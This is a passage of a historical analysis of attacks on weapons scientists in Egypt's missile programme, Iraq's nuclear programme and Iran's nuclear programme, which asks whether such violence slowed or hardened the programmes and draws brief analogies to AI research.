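After the Suez war of 1956, Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, wanted missiles that could reach Israel because he doubted his bombers could get through. According to NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview*, he first tried to buy them, notably from the Soviet Union. Then he hired Germans and Austrians to build them in Egypt.

From 1958, companies belonging to the arms dealer Hassan Kamil advertised in German and Austrian newspapers and recruited up to 600 specialists. Most of them built jet fighters at Helwan, south of Cairo. In *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (2014), the historian Thomas Riegler estimates that no more than 20 Germans worked on missiles, at a separate factory in Heliopolis. A few had worked on the V-2, but most came from a struggling research institute in Stuttgart that Eugen Sänger had founded. Newspapers often counted the aircraft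 and missile staff together, so a report that 100 German scientists had left Egypt was mostly about people who hadn't worked on missiles.

The missile team was even more fragile than its size suggests. Wolfgang Pilz, who led it after Sänger went home in 1961, said that more than half its members were young engineers and technicians. Egyptians did the practical work, and the Germans checked it. Sänger thought only about three really skilled West German specialists remained, according to *German Scientist Admits He Built High Space Rocket for Egypt*, a report by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA).

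In July 1962 Egypt fired four rockets and paraded 20 more through Cairo. Pilz had already drawn up an order for parts for 900 rockets. In the 1963 National Intelligence Estimate *The Advanced Weapons Programs of the UAR and Israel* (the UAR, or United Arab Republic, was Egypt's official name at the time), American intelligence analysts expected the larger missile to carry about 230 kilograms, less than a quarter of the V-2's load. They called the programme "totally dependent on outside assistance" and thought it could not continue if the West Germans withdrew or foreign parts stopped arriving.

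### The attacks and what they cost Israel

Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, tried to drive the specialists out, first with threats and then with violence, in a campaign that became known as Operation Damocles. Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the missile team, disappeared in September 1962. In November, attacks badly injured Pilz's secretary and killed five Egyptian workers at the missile factory. Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, survived an assassination attempt in West Germany in February 1963. The campaign killed none of the team's leading engineers.

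Israel's campaign against the engineers became public in March 1963, when Swiss police in Basel arrested an Israeli, Joseph Ben-Gal, and an Austrian, Otto Joklik. Prosecutors accused them of threatening the daughter of Paul Goercke, one of the leading missile engineers, to make him give up his work. On 12 June a court sentenced both men to two months in prison. They had already served that long, so they were released immediately, as JTA's *Swiss Court Verdict Results in Immediate Release of Israeli Agents* reported. The sentence was light partly because the judges accepted that Ben-Gal believed his country was in mortal danger.

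By then the affair had done more damage to the Israeli government than to the Egyptian one. Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, had relied on Joklik, who had worked briefly for Egypt and described secret plans for radioactive warheads and two atomic bombs. Israeli experts doubted that the plans were technically possible. After the arrests, Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister, urged the defence ministry and the armed forces to review the evidence. They found no proof that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction and concluded that Joklik was a charlatan. Harel resigned on 25 March.

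Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion ordered an end to the operations against the Germans, and his opponents accused him of hiding documents about how dangerous the Germans were. In April he survived a vote of censure in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, by 67 votes to 47. He resigned on 16 June. Blasius (1994), in *Von Adenauer zu Erhard*, counts the accusations over the scientists among his reasons for resigning. Harel had made it harder for the government to back down by encouraging journalists to investigate the Germans. Riegler describes the resulting stories, some of them about death rays, as close to hysteria. Israel also had reason to avoid a long public quarrel with West Germany, which was secretly promising it arms and had offered a loan of $500 million.

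### West Germany considers a ban

The West German government had wanted the missile engineers back before anyone attacked them. In October 1961, it asked Sänger and his colleagues to return. The transport minister, whose ministry helped pay for the Stuttgart institute, demanded that everyone involved with Egypt be dismissed. Sänger complied, but most of his colleagues moved to Cairo for good. The government may have been less strict about aircraft. Heinrich Gronau, who had directed work on the fighters, later said that the government had urged technicians who wanted to come home to stay in Egypt, according to JTA's *German Scientist Says Bonn Knew Its Men Were Aiding Nasser Jet Program*.

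In 1962 West German officials said they had no legal means to stop citizens from taking private jobs abroad. The Basel arrests and a Knesset resolution on 20 March 1963 made that position embarrassing. A week later the cabinet decided that the ambassador in Cairo should speak to the most important scientists and offer them work at home, while ministries considered legislation. The effort to bring the scientists home went slowly, and in May the ambassador advised against discreet approaches to the engineers because he feared they would harm relations with Egypt.

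Franz Böhm, a member of parliament from the governing Christian Democrats, wrote a bill that would have required Germans to get a permit before helping to make certain weapons abroad. It covered advisers and researchers as well as investors. West German embassies were to enforce the law, and the foreign ministry said this would turn them into centres of espionage. Economics officials expected the law to be easy to evade and breaches almost impossible to prove. The research minister warned that it would frighten young scientists away from civilian space projects and encourage more of them to emigrate.

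The most important objection to the law was probably diplomatic. West Germany claimed to be the only legitimate German state, and its diplomats feared that Arab governments would respond to the law by recognising East Germany. They also expected Nasser to replace any Germans he lost with specialists from the Soviet bloc. On 28 June 1963 parliament unanimously asked the government to propose a law. An agenda of the Bundestag, the lower house, shows that the next parliament was still dealing with a draft, and by then the leading missile engineers had left.

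Böhm's permits would have been an unusual version of level 3, because a government would have been vetting its citizens' work for another state. Officials considered them because Israel was pressing hard and because it was shameful for Germans to be building weapons for use against Jews. The permits were meant to stop the engineers' work. This attack on scientists therefore led their own government to consider restricting them, but it did not offer to secure the programme they worked for.

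Austria did less. When Israel complained about the Austrians at Helwan, foreign minister Bruno Kreisky replied that the constitution let citizens work where they liked, but he was willing to encourage Austria's state-owned companies to make them attractive offers.

### Protection in Egypt

Israel and West Germany wanted the engineers to leave Egypt, but Egypt wanted to keep them and could protect them only while they stayed. The threats therefore gave the engineers a reason to stay, which the Mossad cannot have intended. Pilz said in an interview recorded in Egypt that he had no plans to go home because West Germany had not guaranteed his safety, according to JTA's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*. He was still working for Nasser, so he had reasons to make staying sound sensible. But Krug had disappeared from Munich and Kleinwächter had nearly died in a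 small German town, so a frightened engineer could reasonably conclude that Cairo was safer.

Egypt's protection of the specialists was incomplete, as the deaths at the factory had shown, and they were not completely free. When their relations with the government worsened in 1964, Egyptian officials tried to stop some of them from leaving.

### Who left, and when

Few missile engineers left during the attacks. The clearest case of someone leaving out of fear is Joklik, who told the Basel court that he had ended his contract in October 1962 partly because Krug's disappearance worried him. But Joklik was an unreliable witness. Austrian police could not establish that he had ever earned a doctorate, and Riegler thinks he was mainly after money.

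The large departures began about a year after Ben-Gurion stopped the campaign, when 100 specialists left Cairo in the spring of 1964. Egypt had failed to pay some salaries. It had also cancelled Kamil's contract after a quarrel over the financing of supplies, and Kamil told his recruits to go home. Goercke, whom the Basel defendants had tried to scare out of Egypt, left in this period with several other missile engineers. Pilz, the last of the senior men, refused to renew his contract and left secretly in 1965, as JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts Seeks to Replace Them* reported.

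The aircraft staff came and went in larger numbers. About 120 people, 60% of the workforce at a fuselage factory, reportedly gave notice that they would leave at the end of 1964, according to JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay*. But JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reported that more than 120 new Germans arrived from early December, so the total rose. At least 80 specialists then went home within five months in 1965, according to JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo Worked on Rockets*. These numbers came from unnamed people in Cairo and are rough at best.

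In July 1965 Ferdinand Brandner, the Austrian who ran the engine group, told Kreisky that Egypt had run out of foreign currency, so he had to cut his own team by half. The West German foreign ministry learned in late June 1967 that the last foreign missile specialists would soon leave. Egypt dismissed Brandner and all the remaining European aircraft staff in May 1969, after deciding that importing Soviet fighters was cheaper.

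### Why the missiles failed

The timing of the departures is evidence against fear as the main cause, but weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the specialists were on fixed contracts. Pilz's ran until the summer of 1964, and others ended that December. An engineer frightened in early 1963 might have finished his contract and then declined another, so the attacks could have caused departures a year or more later. The new arrivals show that many Germans were still willing to work in Egypt, but they were mostly aircraft technicians, and the worst of the violence had been aimed at the missile programme.

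Better job offers are easier to document as a reason for leaving. When Sänger's colleagues went to Cairo, their institute was in trouble and Egypt offered interesting work at good pay. By 1964 West Germany was expanding a rocket test site at Lampoldshausen and helping to develop a European satellite launcher. The aircraft company Junkers announced that it had hired missile specialists who did not want to extend their Egyptian contracts, according to JTA's *German Aircraft Makers Say Scientists in Egypt Seek Return Home*. Some of the Germans who remained denied that money had drawn their colleagues away (JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt 500 Still at Work There*), but they were hoping for more Egyptian funding. Fear and job offers may also have worked together, since it is much easier to leave because of a threat when you have another job to go to.

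Neither explains why the missiles were so poor while the Germans were still there. In 1963 American analysts found that work on guidance was at an early stage. That December, before the main departures, they predicted that about half the missiles would land more than five to ten miles from their targets. They called the weapon's military value "trifling" in the estimate reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963). In 1965 the Austrian ambassador heard that the missiles still had no guidance system. In 1966 the State Department listed structural faults, guidance trouble and soaring costs in a message reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

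The attacks may have made the guidance problem worse. Krug had bought measuring instruments and other parts for the team, and his disappearance may have discouraged other suppliers. But American analysts thought that many of the best European companies were reluctant to sell to Egypt, and they did not attribute this to violence. Egypt had no precision industry that could make the parts instead.

The program was also short of money. The missiles had probably cost fairly little by 1963, but Egypt had to pay for much of the work in scarce foreign currency, and the jet fighters cost far more. By 1965 the currency shortage was making it hard to pay the Germans. Their morale also suffered from the break between Egypt and West Germany that year, after Nasser received East Germany's leader and West Germany established diplomatic relations with Israel.

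Riegler blames the programme's failure mainly on Egypt's weak industrial base, along with technical faults, staffing problems and overspending, and gives sabotage a small role. Owen Sirrs, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, gives more weight to Israeli coercion and to West Germany's efforts to bring the engineers home, according to Middle East Quarterly's 2007 review of his book, *Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East*. Riegler's explanation fits the dates better. The programme needed the Germans to continue, but even with them it had not produced an accurate missile, and it was losing the means to pay them. The attacks probably persuaded some people to leave sooner, but they are unlikely to be the reason Egypt had no useful missile when it went to war with Israel in June 1967.

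### The freedom to leave

Egypt struggled to keep its specialists largely because they were foreign. Unlike the staff of Arzamas-16 or wartime Peenemünde, Pilz could leave for a country that wanted him back and had jobs in his field. Egypt could delay his departure or withhold his pay, but withholding pay would give him even less reason to stay. Foreign nationals at AI companies can also leave if they can find good work elsewhere.

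A closed state would therefore probably have lost fewer people to the same threats. The Egyptian engineers in the missile programme were in their own country, under a dictatorship, and had no foreign employer trying to recruit them. Some people in Egypt still wanted to continue in 1967, but according to the report that reached the West German foreign ministry, the local technicians did not know enough to do so. With so little local expertise, losing a dozen or so foreigners, for whatever reason, meant losing almost the whole programme.

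## Iraq's nuclear programme after 1980 and 1981

Iraq, like Egypt, at first depended on foreigners. In 1976 it signed a contract with France for Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it not to build nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Saddam Hussein, who became president in 1979, wanted a bomb, and Israel feared that the reactor would make plutonium for one.

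The Iraqi state ran the programme before anyone attacked it, so the programme was already at level 5. Saddam chaired the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, according to NTI, and the IAEA learned this only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's case can therefore show whether attacks make a state that already controls research try harder, and whether the extra effort gets results, but not whether attacks make a state take over research.

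### The killing and the air strike

In April 1979 saboteurs damaged the reactor's core in France, where it was awaiting shipment. Time's *Attack* put the delay at two years, but Fields writes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the reactor had reached Iraq by July 1980. French sources believed that Israelis had warned French scientists and technicians to stay out of Iraq.

Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian-born physicist in the Iraqi programme, arrived in France on 13 June 1980 to test fuel for the reactor. He was killed in Paris before he could go home, according to Al Majalla's *The Long History of Suspicious Deaths of Egyptian Nuclear Scientists*. In 2005 the political scientist Dan Reiter wrote in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Israeli agents may have been responsible for his murder and those of two Iraqi engineers.

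Iran, at war with Iraq, bombed the Osirak reactor site in September 1980 but hit only secondary buildings. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had operated, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned the Israeli attack and said Iraq should receive compensation, as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* recounts. France eventually declined to rebuild the reactor, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay.

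### A monitored reactor and a secret factory

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and chemists then extract it. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment machines raise that share, and Iraq planned to reach 93%.

A country can get a working reactor fairly quickly by buying one, but Osirak would have produced plutonium slowly. In 1979 Iraq's scientists expected about two kilograms a year. The CIA estimated one kilogram, France four and Israel eight. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about five. Secretly making enough for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. It would also have required extra fuel, which France could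 have stopped supplying.

The reactor needed few Iraqi experts because the French supplied so much of the skill. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who later escaped to the West, said in CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003) that French officials asked how many nuclear physicists Iraq had and laughed when they were told three.

No foreign supplier can shut down a secret enrichment programme and no inspector watches it, but the country must design the machines, make or smuggle in the parts, and train people to run them. Iraq's main method, which it began developing in 1982, was electromagnetic separation. Its machines gave uranium atoms an electric charge and sent them past powerful magnets, which bent the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply than those of the heavier ones, so that collectors could catch them separately. According to the Wisconsin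 Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, reaching 93% enrichment meant repeating this in several stages.

Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley had developed the same method for the Manhattan Project. The United States had long since declassified detailed documents about it, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, so Iraq could learn much of it from the public record. Iraq's nuclear programme as a whole still came to use ten major installations and more than 20 factories. A programme that switches from buying a reactor to building enrichment plants needs many more people to reach the same goal, so a larger staff does not by itself show greater determination.

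Iraq stayed in the treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins. According to a book that Reiter quotes, Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who later led the secret programme, advised Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." The LessWrong post against violence predicted that attacked laboratories would remove outside auditors. Iraq similarly lost the French technicians, but mainly because Israel had destroyed the reactor they were there to watch.

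### Jafar's release

The Iraqi government was holding Jafar prisoner when Osirak was bombed. Saddam's regime had arrested a senior colleague, Hussain al-Shahristani, in 1979 for alleged links to a banned party, and arrested Jafar in 1980 for complaining about it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Reiter instead says Jafar had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition.

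In September 1981 Saddam brought Jafar back to work on the nuclear programme, which he eventually ran. Jafar said Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. The new effort had its own organisation and staff, and ample money, according to a 2010 article by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in the New Statesman.

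Jafar had very good reason to accept. The regime had tortured Shahristani for not cooperating, according to a book review in The Washington Times (2000), and Jafar might have faced the same if he refused. Saddam hired hundreds of nuclear scientists, according to the same review. Some may have welcomed the money or wanted to respond to the Israeli attack, but nobody can tell how many would have stayed away if refusing had been safe.

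Leaving was difficult too. Hamza said he decided to leave Iraq after Saddam demanded a single bomb on the eve of the 1991 war, because Hamza thought the only use for one bomb was to drop it on somebody. He did not get out until August 1994, through northern Iraq, and then waited a year for the United States to admit him, according to Daniel Pipes, who interviewed him in 2001.

After the war, a Washington Institute report prepared by Megan Fisher suggested that sanctions should end only if Iraq let several dozen key scientists emigrate with their families. According to the report, this would set the programme back by years, more than any other measure could. But the proposal would have removed dozens of people at once and lawfully, so it is weak evidence about the effect of losing one scientist.

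### Where the growth figures come from

Reiter writes that after the attack the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He cites Hamza's CNN interview and Jafar's memoir, but gives no page number for the memoir.

Hamza's words on CNN support a weaker claim. The 400 were the "scientists and technologists running the program". Iraq had invested the $400 million in the French reactor and related Italian facilities, and it invested the $10 billion in the secret programme that followed. Neither sum was an annual budget, so their ratio does not show how much faster Iraq was spending.

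The larger numbers are much older than the interview. David Kay, who led UN inspections in Iraq, told the US Senate in October 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had been involved. Davis and Kay repeated those numbers in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* and valued the equipment and staff used between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Hamza may simply have been repeating the inspectors' estimates, using the top of their range for the dollar figure.

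The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. This figure covers everyone with relevant training and could be the same estimate reused. A history of the programme on exportcontrols.info puts the number of key individuals at probably only a few hundred. If that is the right group to compare with Hamza's 400, the core of the programme may have grown very little.

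Hamza is also a poor witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar". David Albright, a former inspector who had written an article with Hamza, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. A former head of the CIA defended Hamza. In the same CNN interview, Hamza supported an American-led war to remove Saddam.

His critics also had a stake in the dispute. According to Musings on Iraq's *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (2024), three Iraqi scientists wrote a memoir partly to rebut books by two other Iraqi scientists, which they thought contained misinformation supporting American claims.

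Inspectors found the programme's factories, so it certainly expanded a great deal, but the figures of 400 and 7,000 are not good evidence of a seventeenfold increase. The 7,000 is a rough estimate from the first months of inspections, the 400 rests mainly on one disputed witness, and the two numbers probably count different kinds of people.

### Whether the strike bought time

The strongest evidence that the strike strengthened Iraq's commitment comes from Braut-Hegghammer (2011), who interviewed Jafar and other scientists after the American invasion of 2003. In *Revisiting Osirak*, she found that Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapons capability before the strike was "both directionless and disorganized". In her account, the reactor was meant to teach Iraqis skills they could later use in a reactor without inspectors. The attack then led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. However, she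 calls the attack's effects mixed, because it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

Whether Iraq had a weapons programme before the June 1981 strike depends on the definition of a programme. From 1978 onwards, Saddam told aides in private meetings that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, and Hamza wrote that Saddam ordered scientists to build one in December 1979. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) judged that the strike was a significant setback but probably had not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Saddam probably wanted a bomb all along, and the attack probably persuaded him to give the work a leader, a budget and a clear order.

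People who think the strike delayed Iraq's programme point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose article Reiter was answering, argued that losing Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it could not overcome supply and engineering problems. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, thought the delay was just long enough that Saddam went into the Gulf War without a bomb, and that the defeat and inspections that followed prevented him from ever getting one.

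Reiter replies that Osirak would not have produced a bomb by 1991 either. Its output was low, and France would probably have noticed cheating and cut off the fuel. Iraq also hadn't solved several bomb-design problems, such as how to shape the explosives that squeeze the core, and it would have faced these whether it used plutonium or enriched uranium. This argument is convincing about the reactor, but it doesn't settle what Saddam would have done after finding that he couldn't cheat there. Reiter accepts that Saddam might have started a secret programme anyway, though probably later.

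Pollack's argument also depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, which Israel could not have planned. Without the invasion, nobody would have bombed or inspected the enrichment sites in 1991, and the time gained would have run out. Braut-Hegghammer makes a similar point in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, where she accepts that strikes can gain time but asks what the attackers intend to do with it.

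An official American investigation after the 2003 invasion took a position between the two camps. It found, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2005) quotes, that losing the reactor and failing to replace it "compelled" Iraq to pursue more secret enrichment by the mid-1980s. The strike clearly changed Iraq's method and made the work much harder to detect. It probably also increased Saddam's commitment, but his earlier orders make it hard to tell by how much.

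### What the inspectors found

Ten years after the strike, Iraq had a nuclear industry but no bomb. UN inspectors discovered an electromagnetic separation factory, which Davis and Kay said put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. Iraq was also working on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, with technology acquired from West Germany. By August 1990 one centrifuge worked and Iraq planned to build 1,000. Jafar estimated that year that the 1,000 would be ready in 1993 or 1994. Albright later calculated that both methods together would have produced enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

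Work on the bomb itself was further behind. Iraqi scientists had worked through several designs but solved only some of the problems, and specialists still disagree about how close they were, according to FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to make a single weapon from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, including about 12 kilograms that France had supplied for Osirak and the Israeli strike had left intact. Some inspectors thought Iraq could have had a device by mid-1991, but Reiter doubts it because so much of the engineering was unfinished.

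All these dates are projections, and projects usually run late. The inspectors' knowledge was also incomplete, and major revelations came only after Kamal's defection in 1995, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

Poor management explains at least part of the slowness. Braut-Hegghammer found "gross inefficiencies" in the programme, and Fields describes fitful progress from 1981 to 1987. Iraq tried several ways to enrich uranium at once, as the Manhattan Project had, but it was also fighting a long war with Iran. In 1985 it also started planning a secret reactor, which never got beyond theoretical studies. Iraq dropped the reactor in 1988, apparently because electromagnetic enrichment needed the same resources.

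Braut-Hegghammer's later book on Iraq and Libya argues that state capacity was crucial to how both programmes turned out, according to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*. Libya never came close to a bomb, and a government that badly wants a weapon and funds it generously can still be unable to organise the work.

Secrecy probably slowed the work, but nobody has shown by how many months. Tamsett thought that hiding the work at scattered sites made it harder for scientists and engineers to coordinate. Reiter answers that Tamsett gives no examples, and that Saddam's regime had kept scientists apart long before the strike. The secrecy rules also had gaps, since researchers presented their progress on one enrichment method to a group of colleagues at a conference in 1984. Secrecy helped Iraq greatly in 1991, when the American-led bombing missed significant parts of the programme because the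 planners did not know about them.

### What el-Meshad's death changed

None of this measures the effect of killing el-Meshad. France's first shipment of reactor fuel arrived in Iraq the month after he died, so his death did not visibly delay the project he had travelled to France for. The Arms Control Association article plausibly concludes that the killings of scientists had no material effect on the programme, but it does not say what work el-Meshad's colleagues had to redo or whether anyone refused to replace him.

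Even El-Meshad's position is uncertain. Al Majalla describes him as in charge of Iraq's nuclear programme, but CNN introduced Hamza as the programme's former director. El-Meshad's work on the French reactor may have mattered less than Al Majalla's description suggests, because France was doing most of the engineering.

El-Meshad's absence also had very little time to show, because Iran and Iraq went to war three months after his death and Israel destroyed the reactor within a year. The regime had meanwhile imprisoned two of its own senior scientists, which made an already disorganised programme worse. The surviving evidence is too thin to separate any delay caused by el-Meshad's death from the effects of these other events.

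Saddam's reaction is slightly clearer. He gave Jafar his new orders after the bombing, more than a year after el-Meshad's death, and Jafar remembered him talking about Israel's nuclear weapons and the need to deter its aggression. The programme's expansion in the 1980s is therefore evidence of how a dictator responded to a foreign air strike. There is no sign that el-Meshad's killing had led him to do anything similar.

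## Iran's nuclear scientists from 2010 to 2026

The attacks on Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war all took place within a little over two years. Attacks on Iranian scientists have continued, with long gaps, since 2010, so we can compare what Iran did after each one.

Iran's nuclear programme, like Iraq's, was already at level 5 before anyone attacked its staff. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran runs the uranium enrichment plants. A military research body known by its Persian acronym, SPND, employs many people who once worked on the Amad Plan, a secret project to build a nuclear weapon. Iran scaled that project down and dispersed it in 2003, according to *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025) by FDD, an American think tank that strongly opposes the Iranian government. Iran denies that it ever had a weapons programme. Because control was already in place,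 the question, as in Iraq, is whether attacks tighten it and what happens to the people under it.

### The deaths and who claims them

Attackers killed four people connected with Iran's nuclear programme between January 2010 and January 2012: the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari, the electrical engineering postgraduate Darioush Rezaeinejad, and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked on enrichment. The physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived an attack on the day Shahriari died. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* counts five deaths in those years, but there are only four named victims. Some lists also include Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died of gas poisoning in 2007, possibly in an accident.

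Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for killing its nuclear scientists. All three denied responsibility, according to William Tobey's *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012), though Western officials reportedly confirmed Israel's role later. Israel reportedly stopped the killings in 2013 because the United States, which was negotiating with Iran, pressured it to.

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan and founded SPND, died in an attack on 27 November 2020. Iran's foreign minister suggested that Israel was responsible, and most outside observers agree.

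Estimates of how many scientists were killed before 2025 differ. Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* gives six, which fits the four deaths of 2010–12 plus Hosseinpour and Fakhrizadeh. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* gives ten since 2007 without naming them all.

Israel openly claimed the next killings. On 13 June 2025 it began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. A day later the Israeli military named nine senior scientists it had killed, according to AFP's *Israel military says Friday strikes killed nine Iran nuclear scientists* (2025), and its list later grew to eleven. Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* and several other accounts report at least 14 deaths. The Institute counted 19 by adding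 eight people named in Iranian media to the Israeli list, but it could not connect any of the eight to SPND or the Amad Plan. One was an AI expert who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded, and another was the wife of a man on the Israeli list. Eleven is therefore the firmest count of scientists Israel meant to kill.

The numbers for 2026 are much less certain. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February, and the first strikes killed SPND's chairman, Jabal Amelian, according to CNN. An air strike in March killed Hossein Zaki Dizaji, a nuclear engineer and professor. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the death of a senior scientist on 12 March and of two more later that month, according to Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026). The same article lists Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber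 among people killed "in recent months", but the Institute had already counted him among the dead of June 2025. Totals based on such announcements will probably count some people twice.

The war has not fully ended. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) described a June deal to halt it, but in July Trump called the ceasefire "over" and American strikes resumed, according to RFE/RL's *US Strikes Targets In Iran Hours After Trump Vows To Hit 'Hard'*. Fighting continued into December.

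### Guards and informers

Iran first responded to the killings by giving some scientists bodyguards, a level 2 measure. After June 2025, Al Majalla reports, the authorities moved surviving scientists and their families to new homes and replaced those who taught at universities. These scientists are safer, but they have lost their neighbours, their students and much of their contact with colleagues. This protection may restrict them more than anything in an ordinary vetting system.

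The state also hunted for informers, and wrongly accused at least one man. In January 2011 it announced the arrest of ten Iranians over Ali-Mohammadi's death, and in May 2012 it executed one of them, Majid Jamali Fashi, who had confessed on state television. Western intelligence officials reportedly considered his confession genuine. Another man, Maziyar Ebrahimi, confessed to a part in the killings, but Iran later cleared him. He told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him until he said he was a spy.

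After Fakhrizadeh's death, the intelligence minister said that a member of the armed forces had planned the attack. The government already vetted its nuclear staff, and his statement extended suspicion to the security services that did the vetting.

Not every Iranian spy trial was a response to attacks on scientists. *Iran executes man accused of providing missile info to Israel* (Oduah, 2026) reports the execution in September 2026 of a man accused of passing on secrets about missile sites. A country under foreign air attack will look for spies whether or not any of its scientists have died.

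### Secrecy that came before the killings

Iran had already hidden its weapons research by 2010, so the attacks did not drive it underground. The Institute quotes memoranda from August and September 2003, when the Amad Plan's managers met for eight days to decide how to shrink the project and keep its abilities. They divided the work into an "overt" part, which they could explain as ordinary research, and a "covert" part. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist who died in the June 2025 strikes, assured the others that the number of staff in the two parts would not fall. Ali-Mohammadi wanted the records gathered so that the project would not lose its best people or leave work unfinished.

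Iran carried out that reorganisation more than six years before the first of the 2010 killings, because it feared discovery. It may well have tightened the rules further in response to the later attacks, as Tobey expected. Outsiders can seldom measure how secret a programme is, but any secrecy measures Iran added after 2010 did not stop Israel from taking a large part of the weapons archive in 2018 or identifying the scientists it killed in 2025.

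### Inspectors

Iran's dealings with the IAEA are easier to follow because both sides publish their complaints. At the agency's general conference in September 2011, Abbasi-Davani said that UN and European Union sanctions documents had disclosed scientists' names and addresses, and he urged the agency to "clear its name". Tobey considered the accusation baseless but worried about its possible consequences. Inspectors need to know who does what in a nuclear programme and to talk to those people, and a government can refuse on the grounds that identifying them would make them targets.

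Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers in 2013 and a full one in 2015, which limited enrichment and gave inspectors wider access in return for relief from sanctions. The killing of four scientists had not prevented a settlement. The killings had apparently stopped by then, which may have made a settlement easier to reach.

Iran's response to Fakhrizadeh's death fits the backfire argument better. Within a week, parliament passed a law, over the opposition of President Hassan Rouhani's government, that ordered enrichment to 20% and required the government to restrict inspections if sanctions stayed in place. Iran stopped applying the agency's wider inspection rules in February 2021. But lawmakers had been working on the bill before the attack, and the underlying dispute was about sanctions, which Trump had reimposed after leaving the 2015 agreement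 in 2018. The killing probably gave the bill's supporters the votes and urgency they needed, and an attack on AI researchers might do the same for a stalled bill in Congress.

Since June 2025, Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed. In the quarter before the November 2026 board meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran blames the attacks and the threat of more. It argues that nobody can guarantee that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, would not use inspectors' findings to plan further strikes. It also cites an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's refusal "stonewalling" and say no technical obstacle remains, according to The Jerusalem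 Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

Iran's explanation is partly self-serving, since a government with something to hide would give the same explanation. It is also about military strikes in general, because a fear that inspection data will guide bombs applies to buildings at least as much as to people. Iran would very likely have closed the sites to inspectors even if no scientist had died.

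The dispute over Iran's third enrichment site had several causes. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran responded by announcing the site. It declared a plant at Isfahan to the agency on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but air strikes began that day and prevented the inspection. Inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

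### Who stayed and who took over

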